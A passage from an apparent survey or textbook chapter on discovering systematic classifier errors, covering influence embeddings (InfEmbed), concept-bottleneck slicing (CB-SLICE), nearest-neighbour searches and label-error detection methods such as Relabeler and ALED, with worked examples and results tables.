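For a network with 8.9 million parameters, the Hessian has about 79 trillion entries. InfEmbed, the method of Wang and colleagues, never writes it out. It uses a technique by Schioppa and colleagues that needs only the product of H with a vector, which a computer can obtain without H itself. After 500 such products, the technique has a space of 500 directions that tends to contain those with the highest curvature. InfEmbed keeps the top 100. If M holds these directions as columns and Λ holds their curvatures on its diagonal, then

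H⁻¹ ≈ M Λ⁻¹ Mᵀ.

The influence embedding of an example is

μ(z) = Λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ g(z).

The embedding μ(z) consists of the gradient along each of the 100 directions, divided by the square root of the curvature in that direction. The dot product of two embeddings therefore divides by the full curvature, so μ(z′) · μ(z) equals the approximate influence. In the two-parameter model, the training example becomes (1, −2) and the test example (1, 2), and their dot product is again −3.

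The full record of what influenced a test example has one entry per training example, so for ImageNet it has over a million entries. Wang and colleagues prove that the squared distance between two such records is at most a constant times the squared distance between the two test examples' embeddings. Test examples with similar embeddings therefore have similar records, so k-means can be run on the embeddings instead of the records, which takes less computation because the embeddings are much shorter.

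### Close in representation, opposite in influence

The embedding has a simple form if the analyst uses only the gradients of the last layer and ignores curvature. For two examples with last-layer representations x and x′, labels y and y′, and predicted probabilities p and p′, the dot product of the gradients is

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′).

Two examples thus end up close together if their representations are similar and the predictions are wrong in the same direction.

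Suppose a classifier computes the score −1.2x₁ + 2x₂ and converts it into the probability p of "waterbird". It misclassifies all three of these images. Each gradient is (p − y)x, with y = 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird.

| Image | Label | Representation | Probability of "waterbird" | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | waterbird | (2, 1) | 0.40 | (−1.2, −0.6) |
| B | landbird | (2, 1.4) | 0.60 | (1.2, 0.84) |
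| C | waterbird | (4, 2) | 0.31 | (−2.76, −1.38) |

The representations of A and B are 0.4 apart and those of A and C are 2.2 apart, so clustering the representations would put A with B. The gradients of A and B are 2.8 apart and those of A and C are 1.7 apart, so InfEmbed would put A with C. A training image of a waterbird at (1, 1) has an influence of 0.56 on A, 1.28 on C and −0.63 on B. Removing it would make the model's predictions worse on A and C and better on B.

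Domino would probably separate A from B too, but the user has to choose γ, which sets the balance between errors and representation, whereas InfEmbed's formula determines that balance. With last-layer gradients alone, InfEmbed always puts two errors with the same label, prediction and representation in the same cluster, whatever caused them. Gradients from earlier layers can separate them but require more computation.

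### Splitting until a slice qualifies

As with other clustering methods, the number of clusters is hard to choose, so Wang and colleagues offer a variant called InfEmbed-Rule. The user sets a minimum size and a maximum accuracy, such as 25 images and 40%. The procedure returns any group that meets both conditions and discards any group below the minimum size. It splits every other group into three with k-means and checks each part the same way. A large group with low enough accuracy therefore stays whole. But if an early split divides a group of 40 similar errors into two sets of 20, the procedure may discard both.

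To explain a slice, the analyst adds up its members' embeddings and takes the dot product of this sum with each training example's embedding. The training examples with the most negative dot products are the slice's opponents, the ones that most harmed the model's predictions on the slice.

### What the slices contained

Wang and colleagues first applied the rule to a standard ImageNet network with an accuracy of about 70%. They found 25 slices with 954 images in total, on which the network's accuracy was 34.9%. Low accuracy was expected because the rule requires it. In one slice, the network mostly mistook sidewinders for horned vipers, and the strongest opponents were pictures of horned vipers. In another, it mistook wedding gowns for grooms, and the opponents were pictures labelled "groom" that also showed a gown.

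One slice combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. All the opponents shown contained a clock hand, which is shaped like a thin snake. A method that clusters each class separately could not have returned this slice. However, the researchers looked for opponents among the test images, because these come from the same source as the training images. The network had never trained on these opponents, so the clock hands suggest a cause, but the researchers did not trace the errors to actual training data.

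The second case was a language model that sorts news articles into four topics. It made 475 errors on 7,600 test articles. With 25 clusters, nine slices had at least ten articles and an accuracy of at most 10%, and together they held 92% of the errors. In one slice, the model classified all 45 business articles as "world", perhaps because they named countries. Another slice had 139 articles, most of them labelled "science/technology" but classified by the model as "business". They covered companies such as Google and Intel. Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels are wrong.

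These slices are close to a plain list of errors sorted by label and prediction. We cannot tell from them how often the model correctly classifies business articles that contain a country name, which is the same problem Plumb and colleagues warned about with the slice of misclassified zebras.

In the third case, the cause of the errors was known in advance. The task was to assign hand X-rays to one of five age groups, and Wang and colleagues added an artefact to every training image of the "mid-puberty" group but to none of the test images. They did this three times, with a tag, a stripe and a blur. Each time, the slice with the lowest accuracy consisted mainly of mid-puberty images, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the artefact.

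The blur is the most interesting of the three because a heatmap can easily miss it, as Adebayo and colleagues had argued. But every mid-puberty training image had the blur, so the 80% only shows that most opponents came from that class. This is still a useful warning, since images of a class normally help the classifier recognise that class, though the analyst would then have to notice the blur.

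In a fourth case, the dataset was too small to support firm conclusions. A COVID-19 classifier made 25 errors on 107 chest X-rays, and InfEmbed divided the images into clusters of 94, 6 and 7. Wang and colleagues point out that the false alarms included legionella cases in the second cluster and SARS cases in the third. But the second cluster has only four false alarms, so its 25% legionella rate comes from a single image.

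### How far to trust an influence estimate

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the estimates with the actual effect of removing an example and training further. The table shows the rank correlation between the two for the 40 most influential training images, where 1 is perfect agreement. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

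| Network | MNIST, test image with the highest loss | MNIST, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2,600 parameters | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Agreement is mostly better for the image with the highest loss, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone studying errors. On ImageNet, agreement was below 0.15 for both test images the researchers tried. This was partly due to the comparison itself. Training the network for two more rounds on all the data lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679, and a change like that could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. The researchers suggest measuring the influence of groups instead.

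*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists three sources of error in influence estimates that Bae and colleagues had identified. The outcome of retraining depends more on the starting parameters than on the removed example, developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the constant that researchers add to make the Hessian invertible changes the quantity being estimated. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian and reports results as good as those of the best classical estimates.

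Poor approximations of the inverse Hessian also lower the correlation with retraining. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) refined a common approximation with a few hundred extra steps per query. The correlation rose to about 0.5 in many settings, and often to 0.6 when they averaged over several trained networks. For one convolutional network, refinement and averaging together gave 0.6, compared with 0.25 for the common approximation.

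They also found that good estimates require the directions of low curvature, which InfEmbed discards. In the two-parameter model, keeping only the direction with curvature 4 would give an influence of 1 instead of −3, and the harmful training example would seem helpful. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues did not test InfEmbed, and its clusters may be useful even if the estimates are poor, because errors with similar gradients are still grouped together. Poor estimates affect the opponents more, since these depend on the sign and order of the estimates.

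The training examples that most influence a prediction do not always contain the property that matters. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or support a certain fact. For each case that only the fully trained model got right, they examined the ten most influential sentences. The share with the target pattern was as high as 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the share with the target information was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences were related, such as ones that mentioned Paris when the fact was that Paris is the capital of France.

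The researchers studied language models and used different approximations from InfEmbed's. Still, the result suggests that opponents will usually contribute to a slice's errors, though the feature the opponents visibly share may not be the cause. A developer could check this by retraining the model after removing the opponents or editing out the shared feature. Wang and colleagues did not run this check in any of their case studies.

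### Concept bottleneck models and CB-SLICE

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier in two parts. The first part, the concept encoder, takes an image and predicts whether each named concept, such as "black bill" or "medium size", is present. The second part, the label predictor, computes the class label from these predictions alone. Training requires concept labels as well as class labels. Anyone can change a concept prediction by hand and see how this affects the predicted class label. Researchers call this an intervention.

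CB-SLICE uses only the held-out images that such a model misclassifies. First it selects the concepts to which the wrong answers are most sensitive. For concept i, with predicted probability c, the score for one image is

T_i = (1 − c) × KL(prediction with the concept absent, original prediction) + c × KL(prediction with the concept present, original prediction),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Suppose the encoder gives "medium size" a probability of 0.7 and the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.8. The label predictors in these experiments receive only a yes or no for each concept, so setting the concept to "present" changes nothing. Setting it to "absent" lowers the probability of "waterbird" to 0.3, a divergence of 0.58, and the score is 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.17. The method averages the scores over the errors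 in each class and keeps the top ten concepts per class.

The score doesn't depend on whether the concept prediction was correct, and it falls as the encoder becomes more certain. With a probability of 0.99 for "medium size", the score would be 0.006, so a concept that the encoder predicts wrongly but very confidently can be left out even if it determines the answer.

The second step clusters the errors with a Gaussian mixture. Each image is represented by its scores for the selected concepts, before the encoder converts them into probabilities. Two extra terms in the objective favour slices whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. These terms adapt Domino's use of labels and predictions to concepts. An image of a small bird that the encoder classified as medium-sized should therefore be grouped with others that have the same error.

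The third step finds the concepts that define each slice by changing one concept at a time and measuring how much an image's slice membership changes. Comparing the predicted values of these concepts with their true labels then shows whether the encoder predicted them incorrectly.

#### What the concepts revealed

On Waterbirds, one slice contained landbirds that the model had classified as waterbirds. The slice's defining concepts included "medium size", which the encoder had wrongly predicted. About 94% of the images with that concept label are waterbirds, so the mistake pushed the label predictor towards the wrong class. The water background alone does not explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. Domino's descriptions of such slices mostly mentioned the background.

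In another test, the model added two handwritten digits between 0 and 3. In one slice, it read certain 3s on the right as 2s and so answered 5 instead of 6. Another slice contained pairs of 1s that were not red, whereas 90% of the pairs of 1s in training were. The encoder read both digits correctly, but the label predictor still gave the wrong sum. The first error could be addressed by adding more varied 3s to the training data, and the second by adding more pairs of 1s in other colours. The second slice is also an exception to the premise of *CB-SLICE* that systematic errors must start with the concept predictions.

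Since CB-SLICE leaves out correctly classified images, a slice has no error rate. But the concepts that define a slice have labels, so a developer can look up every image with the same combination of concepts and calculate the accuracy on them.

#### What the explanation requires

The explanation is tied to the prediction because the label predictor receives only the concepts. If changing "medium size" changes the prediction, the prediction depended on that concept. This holds only for a concept bottleneck model, which can behave differently from the classifier a developer wants to examine. The table compares accuracy on known failing groups for an ordinary network and two bottleneck models, one whose parts were trained in turn and one whose parts were trained together. The cat and dog images come from MetaShift, where most cats in the training images are indoors and most dogs are outdoors.

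| Group | Ordinary network | Bottleneck, in turn | Bottleneck, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 83.2% | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Dogs indoors | 76.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

The groups with waterbirds, cats and dogs have only 44 to 50 images each, but the gaps are large. CB-SLICE therefore explains some errors that the ordinary network would not make. Training also took longer, with at least 400 passes through the photographs instead of 25.

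The concepts also have to be adequate. Waterbirds has 112 concept labels for the birds' parts and features, and the researchers added four for the background. For MetaShift they used CLIP to assign the concept labels, so there the method depends on an outside model, which they criticise in other methods. If the list lacks the property that causes a failure, the slice shows only the effects of that property. For example, blurred pictures might appear as a group of birds with a misread bill, and the explanation would not mention blur.

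### Two kinds of cause

InfEmbed traces an error to the training examples that encouraged it, while CB-SLICE traces it to the wrongly predicted concept that produced it. Both explanations are incomplete, since InfEmbed doesn't show which features of those examples did the harm, nor does CB-SLICE show why the encoder got the concept wrong. CB-SLICE's explanation is easier to check, because a developer can change the concept's value and run the label predictor again. Checking an influence estimate requires retraining the model, which can give noisy results.

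InfEmbed is worth the computation if the developer has the training data and intends to change it, particularly if wrong labels or an artefact in one class are likely. It also suits audio and other data that lack a good outside encoder. Most of the computation goes into the Hessian products and the gradients for the training set, so it makes sense to start with the last layer and search for opponents only for the slices that look interesting. In the researchers' own tests on planted failures, InfEmbed beat Domino in most settings.

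CB-SLICE also scored well on planted failures, but few developers would build a bottleneck model and label a hundred concepts just to analyse one classifier. It makes most sense where concept labels already exist, or where the deployed model is already a bottleneck model because users need to see the reasons for each prediction. For an ordinary network without concept labels, a developer can run Domino in under a minute and save the influence calculations for slices whose cause remains unclear.

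## Searching outward from a suspicious example

Sometimes a search starts when a tester notices a single suspicious case, such as a strange error, a heatmap with its highest scores in the wrong place, or a doubtful label. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-5, which answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, and both would follow from a tendency to place cold cities too far north. Looking up the neighbours of a single error can show whether it belongs to such a pattern.

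### The search step by step

The analyst starts from the suspicious example and chooses what to compare based on why it is suspicious. If a heatmap looks wrong, attribution maps are the best choice. If the classifier got an ordinary-looking image wrong, its own representations show which training images it treats as similar. If the label is doubtful, a model that has not trained on that label is safer, because a network that has memorised a wrong label may place the example among members of the wrong class.

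The analyst then retrieves about ten neighbours from the training data, which may show where the classifier learned the fault, and another ten from held-out data, which show whether it recurs on new examples. For each neighbour, the analyst compares the label, prediction and explanation with those of the seed, and marks whether the neighbour has the same fault. Writing down the criterion first, such as "has a source tag, and the tag has high relevance", helps keep the search from drifting from one vague resemblance to the next.

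The neighbours with the fault become the seeds of the next round. The search stops when new neighbours have the fault no more often than random examples from the same class. About a fifth of the horse pictures described earlier had a source tag, so ten random ones would include about two with tags. A search from one tagged picture might go as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Round | Seeds | New pictures found | New pictures with a tag |
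|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 34 | 27 |
| 3 | 27 | 31 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 20 | 4 |

The search can stop after round 4, when the share of tagged pictures has fallen to 20%. By then it has found 53 tagged pictures, including the seed. Because the search moves towards faulty examples by design, their share among all the results is not an error rate for any real group.

A search can also stop too early. The tagged horses formed separate clusters for portrait and landscape pictures, so a search that starts from a portrait picture may never reach the landscape ones. Searching again with a different representation, or from a seed that obviously differs from the first, reduces this risk.

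### Exact and approximate search

An exact search computes the distance from the seed to every example. With a million examples and 768 numbers per representation, this takes about 768 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second, so a search from a few seeds needs no shortcuts. Shortcuts become useful when checking every label against its neighbours, because each of the million examples is then a seed and the total rises to 768 trillion multiplications.

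Approximate methods avoid most of these comparisons. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar vectors the same code with high probability. The simplest version for cosine distance (theirs was more elaborate) draws random planes through the origin and records on which side of each plane a vector lies. Two vectors at an angle θ lie on the same side of a random plane with probability 1 − θ/180°. With 16 planes, the chance that they agree on all of them is

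(170/180)¹⁶ = 0.40 for an angle of 10°, and (120/180)¹⁶ = 0.0015 for an angle of 60°.

With ten independent sets of 16 planes, two vectors 10° apart have a 99.4% chance of matching on all 16 planes in at least one set, while two vectors 60° apart have a 1.5% chance. The computer then calculates exact distances only for the matches. Missing an occasional neighbour barely affects a vote among ten, but it matters to an analyst who wants every member of a group, so it makes sense to use exact search for the last rounds.

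Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, stored their training representations with FAISS, a software library for fast neighbour search. Building this store takes one pass through the training set, and every later search can reuse it. They report that the approach was about 300 times faster than influence functions on datasets with fewer than 2,000 examples.

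### Hubs

Some examples, called hubs, turn up in the neighbour lists of many unrelated seeds. They are a side effect of having many dimensions. Suppose most examples, including the seeds, lie at a distance r from the average of the data, in all directions. With hundreds of dimensions, the directions of two such examples are almost always close to a right angle, so the examples are about 1.41r apart. An example near the average is only about r away from all of them, so it is closer to a seed than most examples that really resemble that seed.

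Each list has k places, so an example appears in k lists on average, but a hub may appear in hundreds. Its presence in the seed's list is therefore only weak evidence that the two are related. The analyst can count how often each example appears across all lists and give less weight to those that appear far more than k times. A stricter rule keeps a neighbour only if the seed is also among that neighbour's own k nearest. A hub has only k places in its own list, so this rule removes it from most seeds' lists. But it can also remove the true neighbours of an unusual seed, since they often have closer neighbours of their own.

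Examples that often appear as neighbours can still be useful to the classifier. Rajani and colleagues trained a text classifier on 1,666 examples, removed the 10% that appeared most often as neighbours, and trained it again. Its performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed a random 10%. They take this as evidence that the model relies on an example's neighbours to classify it. The result shows that the most frequent neighbours matter as a group, but showing that a particular neighbour affected a particular prediction would require removing that neighbour alone.

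### Training neighbours of an error

Deep k-nearest neighbours, the method of Papernot and McDaniel, looks up the training neighbours of an input in every layer of a network. For each candidate label j, it counts the neighbours with a different label:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ (number of the k neighbours of x in layer λ whose label is not j).

The method compares this count with the counts for a calibration set, a few hundred held-out examples with known labels. Let p_j be the share of calibration examples whose count is at least as high. The method predicts the label with the highest p_j and reports this value as the prediction's credibility. The prediction's confidence is one minus the second-highest p_j.

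Suppose the input is a picture of a waterbird on land, the network has three layers, and k is 10.

| Layer | Neighbours labelled "waterbird" | Neighbours labelled "landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 |

The count is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 against "landbird" and 4 + 6 + 9 = 19 against "waterbird". If 8 of 100 calibration examples have a count of at least 11 and one has a count of at least 19, the method predicts "landbird" with a confidence of 0.99 and a credibility of 0.08. "Landbird" is clearly the better label, but the training data support it much less than a typical correct label. The low credibility makes this picture a good seed, and its neighbours in layer 3 show which landbirds the network confused it with.

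Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, with 75 neighbours per layer. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on all three. For transformed images and images from classes missing from the training data, the average credibility was below 10%, while the network's confidence was between 20% and 50%.

They also argue that an image starts out in its correct class, so some layer must move it to the wrong one. This is questionable for early layers, where neighbours may share little more than colours and edges. An image of a waterbird in a forest may have mostly images of forest birds as neighbours from the start.

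Low credibility is also a poor way to find artefacts. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted a source tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse. In layers that respond to the tag, the nearest training pictures would probably be tagged horses, which would all support the wrong prediction, so the credibility could be high. But an analyst who looked at the neighbours would see horses with the same line of text as the car.

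#### Colours and negations

Rajani and colleagues searched only the last layer's representations, which worked best for their text classifiers. The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Before searching, they rescaled each entry of the representations to the same average and spread, so that no entry dominated the distances just because its values were large.

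In one pair, the first sentence described a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt who jumped into the air, and the second stated that his feet were off the ground. The researchers had trained BERT, a widely used language model, on the 1,666 examples, and it predicted a contradiction for this pair. The four nearest training pairs were about boxers, a woman with a bottle, a woman with dogs and a runner. All four mentioned colours and had the label "contradiction". The researchers then confirmed that BERT was using the colours by applying LIME, which alters the words of an input to estimate how much each one contributes to the prediction.

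BERT classified this pair correctly after training on extra pairs, which crowd workers had edited just enough to change the label. But it made a new error on another pair, whose four nearest neighbours all had "not" in the second sentence. Three were labelled "contradiction", and the fourth should have been. LIME again confirmed the suspicion. "Not" had also become more common in the training data, rising from about 37% to 60%. On pairs with a negation where the second sentence follows from the first, accuracy was 10% lower with the extra training pairs than without them.

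The accuracy figure is stronger evidence than the four neighbours, which could easily have been misleading on their own. In the retrained model, the neighbours of the jumping-man pair also contained negations, but all of them had the label for "follows", so someone who started from that pair might have concluded the opposite.

#### Highlighting the shared feature

A list of neighbours does not show which feature they share with the seed, and an analyst may pick the wrong one. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) proposes training-feature attribution, which retrieves a relevant training example and then highlights the words in it that matter to the test prediction. For the test sentence "yo! that's sick", the method might retrieve "shut up!" and highlight the exclamation mark. Highlighting words only in the test sentence would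 not show what the model had learned from, and retrieving "shut up!" without highlighting might suggest that the rude words were responsible.

In a simplified model of such highlighting, the representation of a text is the sum of its word vectors, and similarity is the dot product. Suppose the test sentence has the representation (1, 3). In the training sentence, "shut" and "up" each contribute (0.5, 0) and the exclamation mark contributes (0, 3), for a total of (1, 3). The similarity is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, and 9 of that comes from the exclamation mark.

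On several text benchmarks with known artefacts, training-feature attribution could outperform methods that use only one of its two parts. In a small user study, it also helped people find artefacts. It is best suited to artefacts that are single words or marks. In the colour example, the highlighted words would differ from one neighbour to the next, and the analyst would still have to notice that they are all colours.

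### Neighbours that disagree with a label

The neighbour-vote rule flags an example's label as doubtful if most of its k nearest neighbours have a different label. Suppose a picture is labelled "husky" and 8 of its 10 nearest neighbours are labelled "wolf". If all eleven pictures show the same kind of animal and one label in ten is wrong at random, at least 8 of the 10 neighbours would disagree with a correct label less than once in a million cases, so the "husky" label is almost certainly wrong.

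The conclusion depends on both assumptions. The picture may show a real husky in the snow whose nearest neighbours are wolves in the snow, because the representation mostly captures the background. The rule then flags a correct label on a member of a rare subpopulation, so a person should look at the picture before anyone changes its label or deletes it.

Rajani and colleagues tested a version with a single neighbour. They gave 10% of the 1,666 training examples wrong labels and compared BERT's prediction for each validation example with the label of its nearest training example. They flagged the training example if the two differed. Of the flagged labels, 84% were wrong, and the method found 73% of the wrong labels. They would have had to check about 65% of the training set to find as many by ranking the training examples by loss.

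#### When most of the neighbours are wrong

The assumption that errors are scattered at random can fail more seriously. Suppose 100 pictures of wolves form a tight cluster, and one labeller has marked 80 of them as huskies. A typical picture has eight neighbours labelled "husky" and two labelled "wolf". The rule therefore accepts a wrongly labelled wolf, because only two of its ten neighbours disagree, and flags a correctly labelled one, because eight disagree. If a program then replaces flagged labels with the majority label, nearly all 100 wolves become huskies.

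The table shows how the rule's results change as the share of wrong labels grows. It assumes ten neighbours with independent labels, a flag when at least six disagree, and errors that all produce the same wrong label.

| Share of labels in the cluster that are wrong | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 0.01% |
| 40% | 63% | 17% |
| 60% | 17% | 63% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 97% |

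The rule reverses at 50%. More neighbours make this worse above 50%, because the vote then reflects the wrong majority more reliably.

#### Crop maps

In *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets*, Shah, Van Tricht and colleagues (2026) saw this difference between scattered and systematic errors in satellite data. They worked on WorldCereal, a global crop-mapping system whose millions of labelled points come from land registers, field surveys and older maps. Their detector compares each point only with others of the same label in the same area, rather than taking a vote, because wheat in temperate Europe looks different from wheat elsewhere. It measures each point's cosine distance to the centre of this local group and its average distance to its nearest neighbours in the group. It flags points that score far above the group's median, up to a limit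 of 10% of the group.

They planted three kinds of error in the labels of five regions. Some points received a random label, some received the label of another crop in the same area, and in some cases every point from one source received a wrong label. The table shows how much more common the planted errors were among the flagged points than overall.

| Planted errors | Concentration among flagged points | AUC |
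|---|---|---|
| Random label | 2.5 to 5.0 times chance | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| Label of another local crop | 2.6 to 3.8 times chance | 0.66 to 0.76 |
| Every point from one source | about 1.0 times chance | about 0.50 |

When every label from a source is wrong, the points form a consistent group of their own, so none stands out. The detector then does no better than picking points at random.

Even fivefold concentration leaves a reviewer with a lot of work. If 5% of the labels are wrong, only a quarter of the flagged points are planted errors. And because the detector flags at most a tenth of the points, it can find at most half of the errors. This fits with Shah and colleagues' results from retraining the crop-mapping model. Removing only the most extreme points or giving doubtful ones less weight worked best, while removing every flagged point was worst on average. With the stricter of two settings,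 the best treatment in each region raised the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) over all crops by 1.2 to 3.4 points. These gains are somewhat inflated, since they come from the best of eleven treatments and repeated runs differed by about 0.8 points anyway.

Comparing labels across sources can reveal errors that affect a whole source. In the wolf example, suppose the 80 wrong labels come from one labeller and the 20 correct ones from another. If only neighbours labelled by the other labeller can vote on each picture, the rule flags all 100 pictures. This doesn't show which labeller is right, but it reveals a systematic disagreement that a person can usually settle by looking at a few pictures.

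### Methods that go beyond the vote

Several recent methods try to correct wrong labels as well as find them, or replace the vote with a better test. They differ in what they compare a doubtful label with, which affects how well they handle systematic errors.

#### Relabeler

*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes Relabeler, which starts with the neighbour vote. Relabeler then trains a classifier on the examples that pass and uses it to check those that fail, accepting any whose original label matches the classifier's prediction. It retrains the classifier on the larger accepted set and repeats the check until no more examples qualify. This second check can recover correct labels near the border between two classes, where neighbours often disagree.

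To correct the remaining labels, Relabeler chooses the label y that maximises

P(y | x) × P(ỹ | x, y),

where x is the example and ỹ its current label. The first factor comes from the classifier, and the second estimates how often labellers would give an example of class y the label ỹ. Suppose a picture has the label "cat", and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, "fox" 0.4 and "cat" 0.1. If labellers call a dog like this one a cat 5% of the time, a fox 20% of the time and a cat 70% of the time, the products are 0.025, 0.08 and 0.07. Relabeler changes the label to "fox", although "dog" was the classifier's first choice.

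The researchers planted errors that were more likely on ambiguous examples and compared Relabeler with Docta-R, which corrects labels from the neighbours' labels alone.

| Dataset | Wrong labels before | After Docta-R | After Relabeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 classes | 40% | 29.7% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 40% | 23.5% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 20% | 32.5% | 20.3% |
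| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 40% | 47.9% | 34.5% |
| Source code, 2 classes | 20% | 38.9% | 19.9% |

Relabeler left fewer wrong labels than Docta-R in every row. But on CIFAR-100 and source code with 20% wrong labels, Relabeler left about as many wrong labels as there were at the start, and Docta-R made the data considerably worse. Only 38% of the labels Relabeler changed on CIFAR-100 at this level ended up correct, compared with 48% for Docta-R. A developer could use Relabeler on such data to find candidates for review, but should not let it change labels automatically.

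Relabeler also did well on CIFAR-10 when the errors followed a pattern, with each class mislabelled mainly as a similar one. It left 9.9% of the labels wrong, against 28.3% for Docta-R. But at most 40% of the labels in these tests were wrong, so most were still correct overall. In a cluster like the wolves, the wrong labels would pass the first vote and become training data for the classifier that does the second check.

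#### A vote among trusted examples

One way to avoid a wrong majority is to take the vote among examples with reliable labels. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) compares each training example with 1,000 validation examples, after planting errors only in the training labels. Each training example's score is the share of its k most similar validation examples that have the same label, and the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

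They tested this on short web search results in eight categories. The table gives the detection accuracy when 5% of the labels are wrong, using representations from two language models. BERT had been trained on those labels, including the wrong ones, while Llama-3.1-8B had no training on this task.

| Planted errors | BERT | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.3% | 51.2% |
| One category swapped for another | 86.7% | 43.2% |
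| Concentrated in a dense cluster | 47.6% | 41.7% |

Even with trusted neighbours, concentrated errors were much harder for BERT, probably because it had learned the wrong labels. When many similar texts share the same wrong label, training can move their representations into the wrong category, as if they belonged there. This could not happen with Llama, whose accuracy fell much less. With 20% wrong labels in dense clusters, the two models were about equally accurate (79.5% and 79.8%), although BERT was much more accurate on random errors.

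Dang and colleagues also tested methods that compare gradients, including influence functions. These methods became much less accurate as the researchers flagged more examples. In a test with randomly planted errors, removing the 20% of examples that looked most suspicious by the angle between gradients lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy from 88.6% to 73.8%, while removing 20% by the similarity of representations raised it slightly, to 89.4%. For swapped categories, the simpler method of removing the examples with the lowest predicted probability for their label did better than either. It raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.4%, compared with 85.0% for the similarity vote.

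#### ALED

*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (ALED; Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares each example with the overall shape of its class rather than with its neighbours. It takes features from just before a network's final classification step and projects them onto the line between the two class means and onto a few random directions. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to each class, using an estimate that largely ignores outliers. It repeats this with ten sets of random directions and averages the results. ALED flags a label if the example is more than twice as likely under the other class's distribution as under its own.

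Suppose the clouds are one-dimensional, with centres at 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. An example at 2.5 with the label of the class at 0 has a likelihood ratio of

exp(−(2.5 − 4)²/2) / exp(−2.5²/2) = 0.325 / 0.044 = 7.4,

so ALED flags it. At 2.1 the ratio is 1.5, and the label passes even though the other class is slightly more likely.

Chaudhry and colleagues planted random errors in 5% of the labels in four medical image datasets. They compared ALED with Cleanlab, a popular tool that uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to look for wrong labels. Each pair in the table gives the share of wrong labels found, then the share of flagged labels that were wrong.

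| Dataset | Cleanlab | ALED |
|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 42.3% / 94.2% | 84.7% / 84.1% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 28.9% / 100.0% | 90.7% / 96.3% |
| RetinaMNIST (retinas) | 14.2% / 25.5% | 46.9% / 32.2% |
| BreastMNIST (breast scans) | 0.0% / 0.0% | 7.4% / 28.6% |

ALED found at least twice as many wrong labels on the first three datasets. Neither method was useful on BreastMNIST, which has only 546 training images. In a separate test on PneumoniaMNIST with 10% wrong labels, removing the labels that ALED flagged cut the retrained classifier's errors by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for Cleanlab. ALED's advantage was smaller for networks without pretraining, probably because their features fit the bell-shaped clouds less well. ALED handles only two classes at a time.

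In principle, ALED could find the 80 mislabelled wolves that the neighbour vote accepts. If the "husky" class has thousands of correct examples, 80 wolves would hardly affect its cloud, and they would still look more like wolves than huskies. But ALED would fail if the network had learned to treat them as huskies, as BERT seems to have done with the dense clusters. The researchers planted only random errors, so their results do not show whether ALED would find a group like this.

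### Near-duplicates

Neighbour search also finds near-duplicates, such as resized copies, consecutive video frames or several scans of one patient. They usually stand out because they are much closer together than ordinary neighbours. If a test image has a near-copy in the training data, the classifier may label it correctly only because it memorised the copy, and a subpopulation with many such copies looks easier than it is. All versions of an example should therefore be on the same side of the train-test split.

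Copies also distort a neighbour vote. If six of ten neighbours are copies of one picture with one copied label, they form a majority but are only one piece of evidence, so the analyst should count them once. Near-duplicates with different labels are worth checking first, because at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

### Asking a person which examples belong

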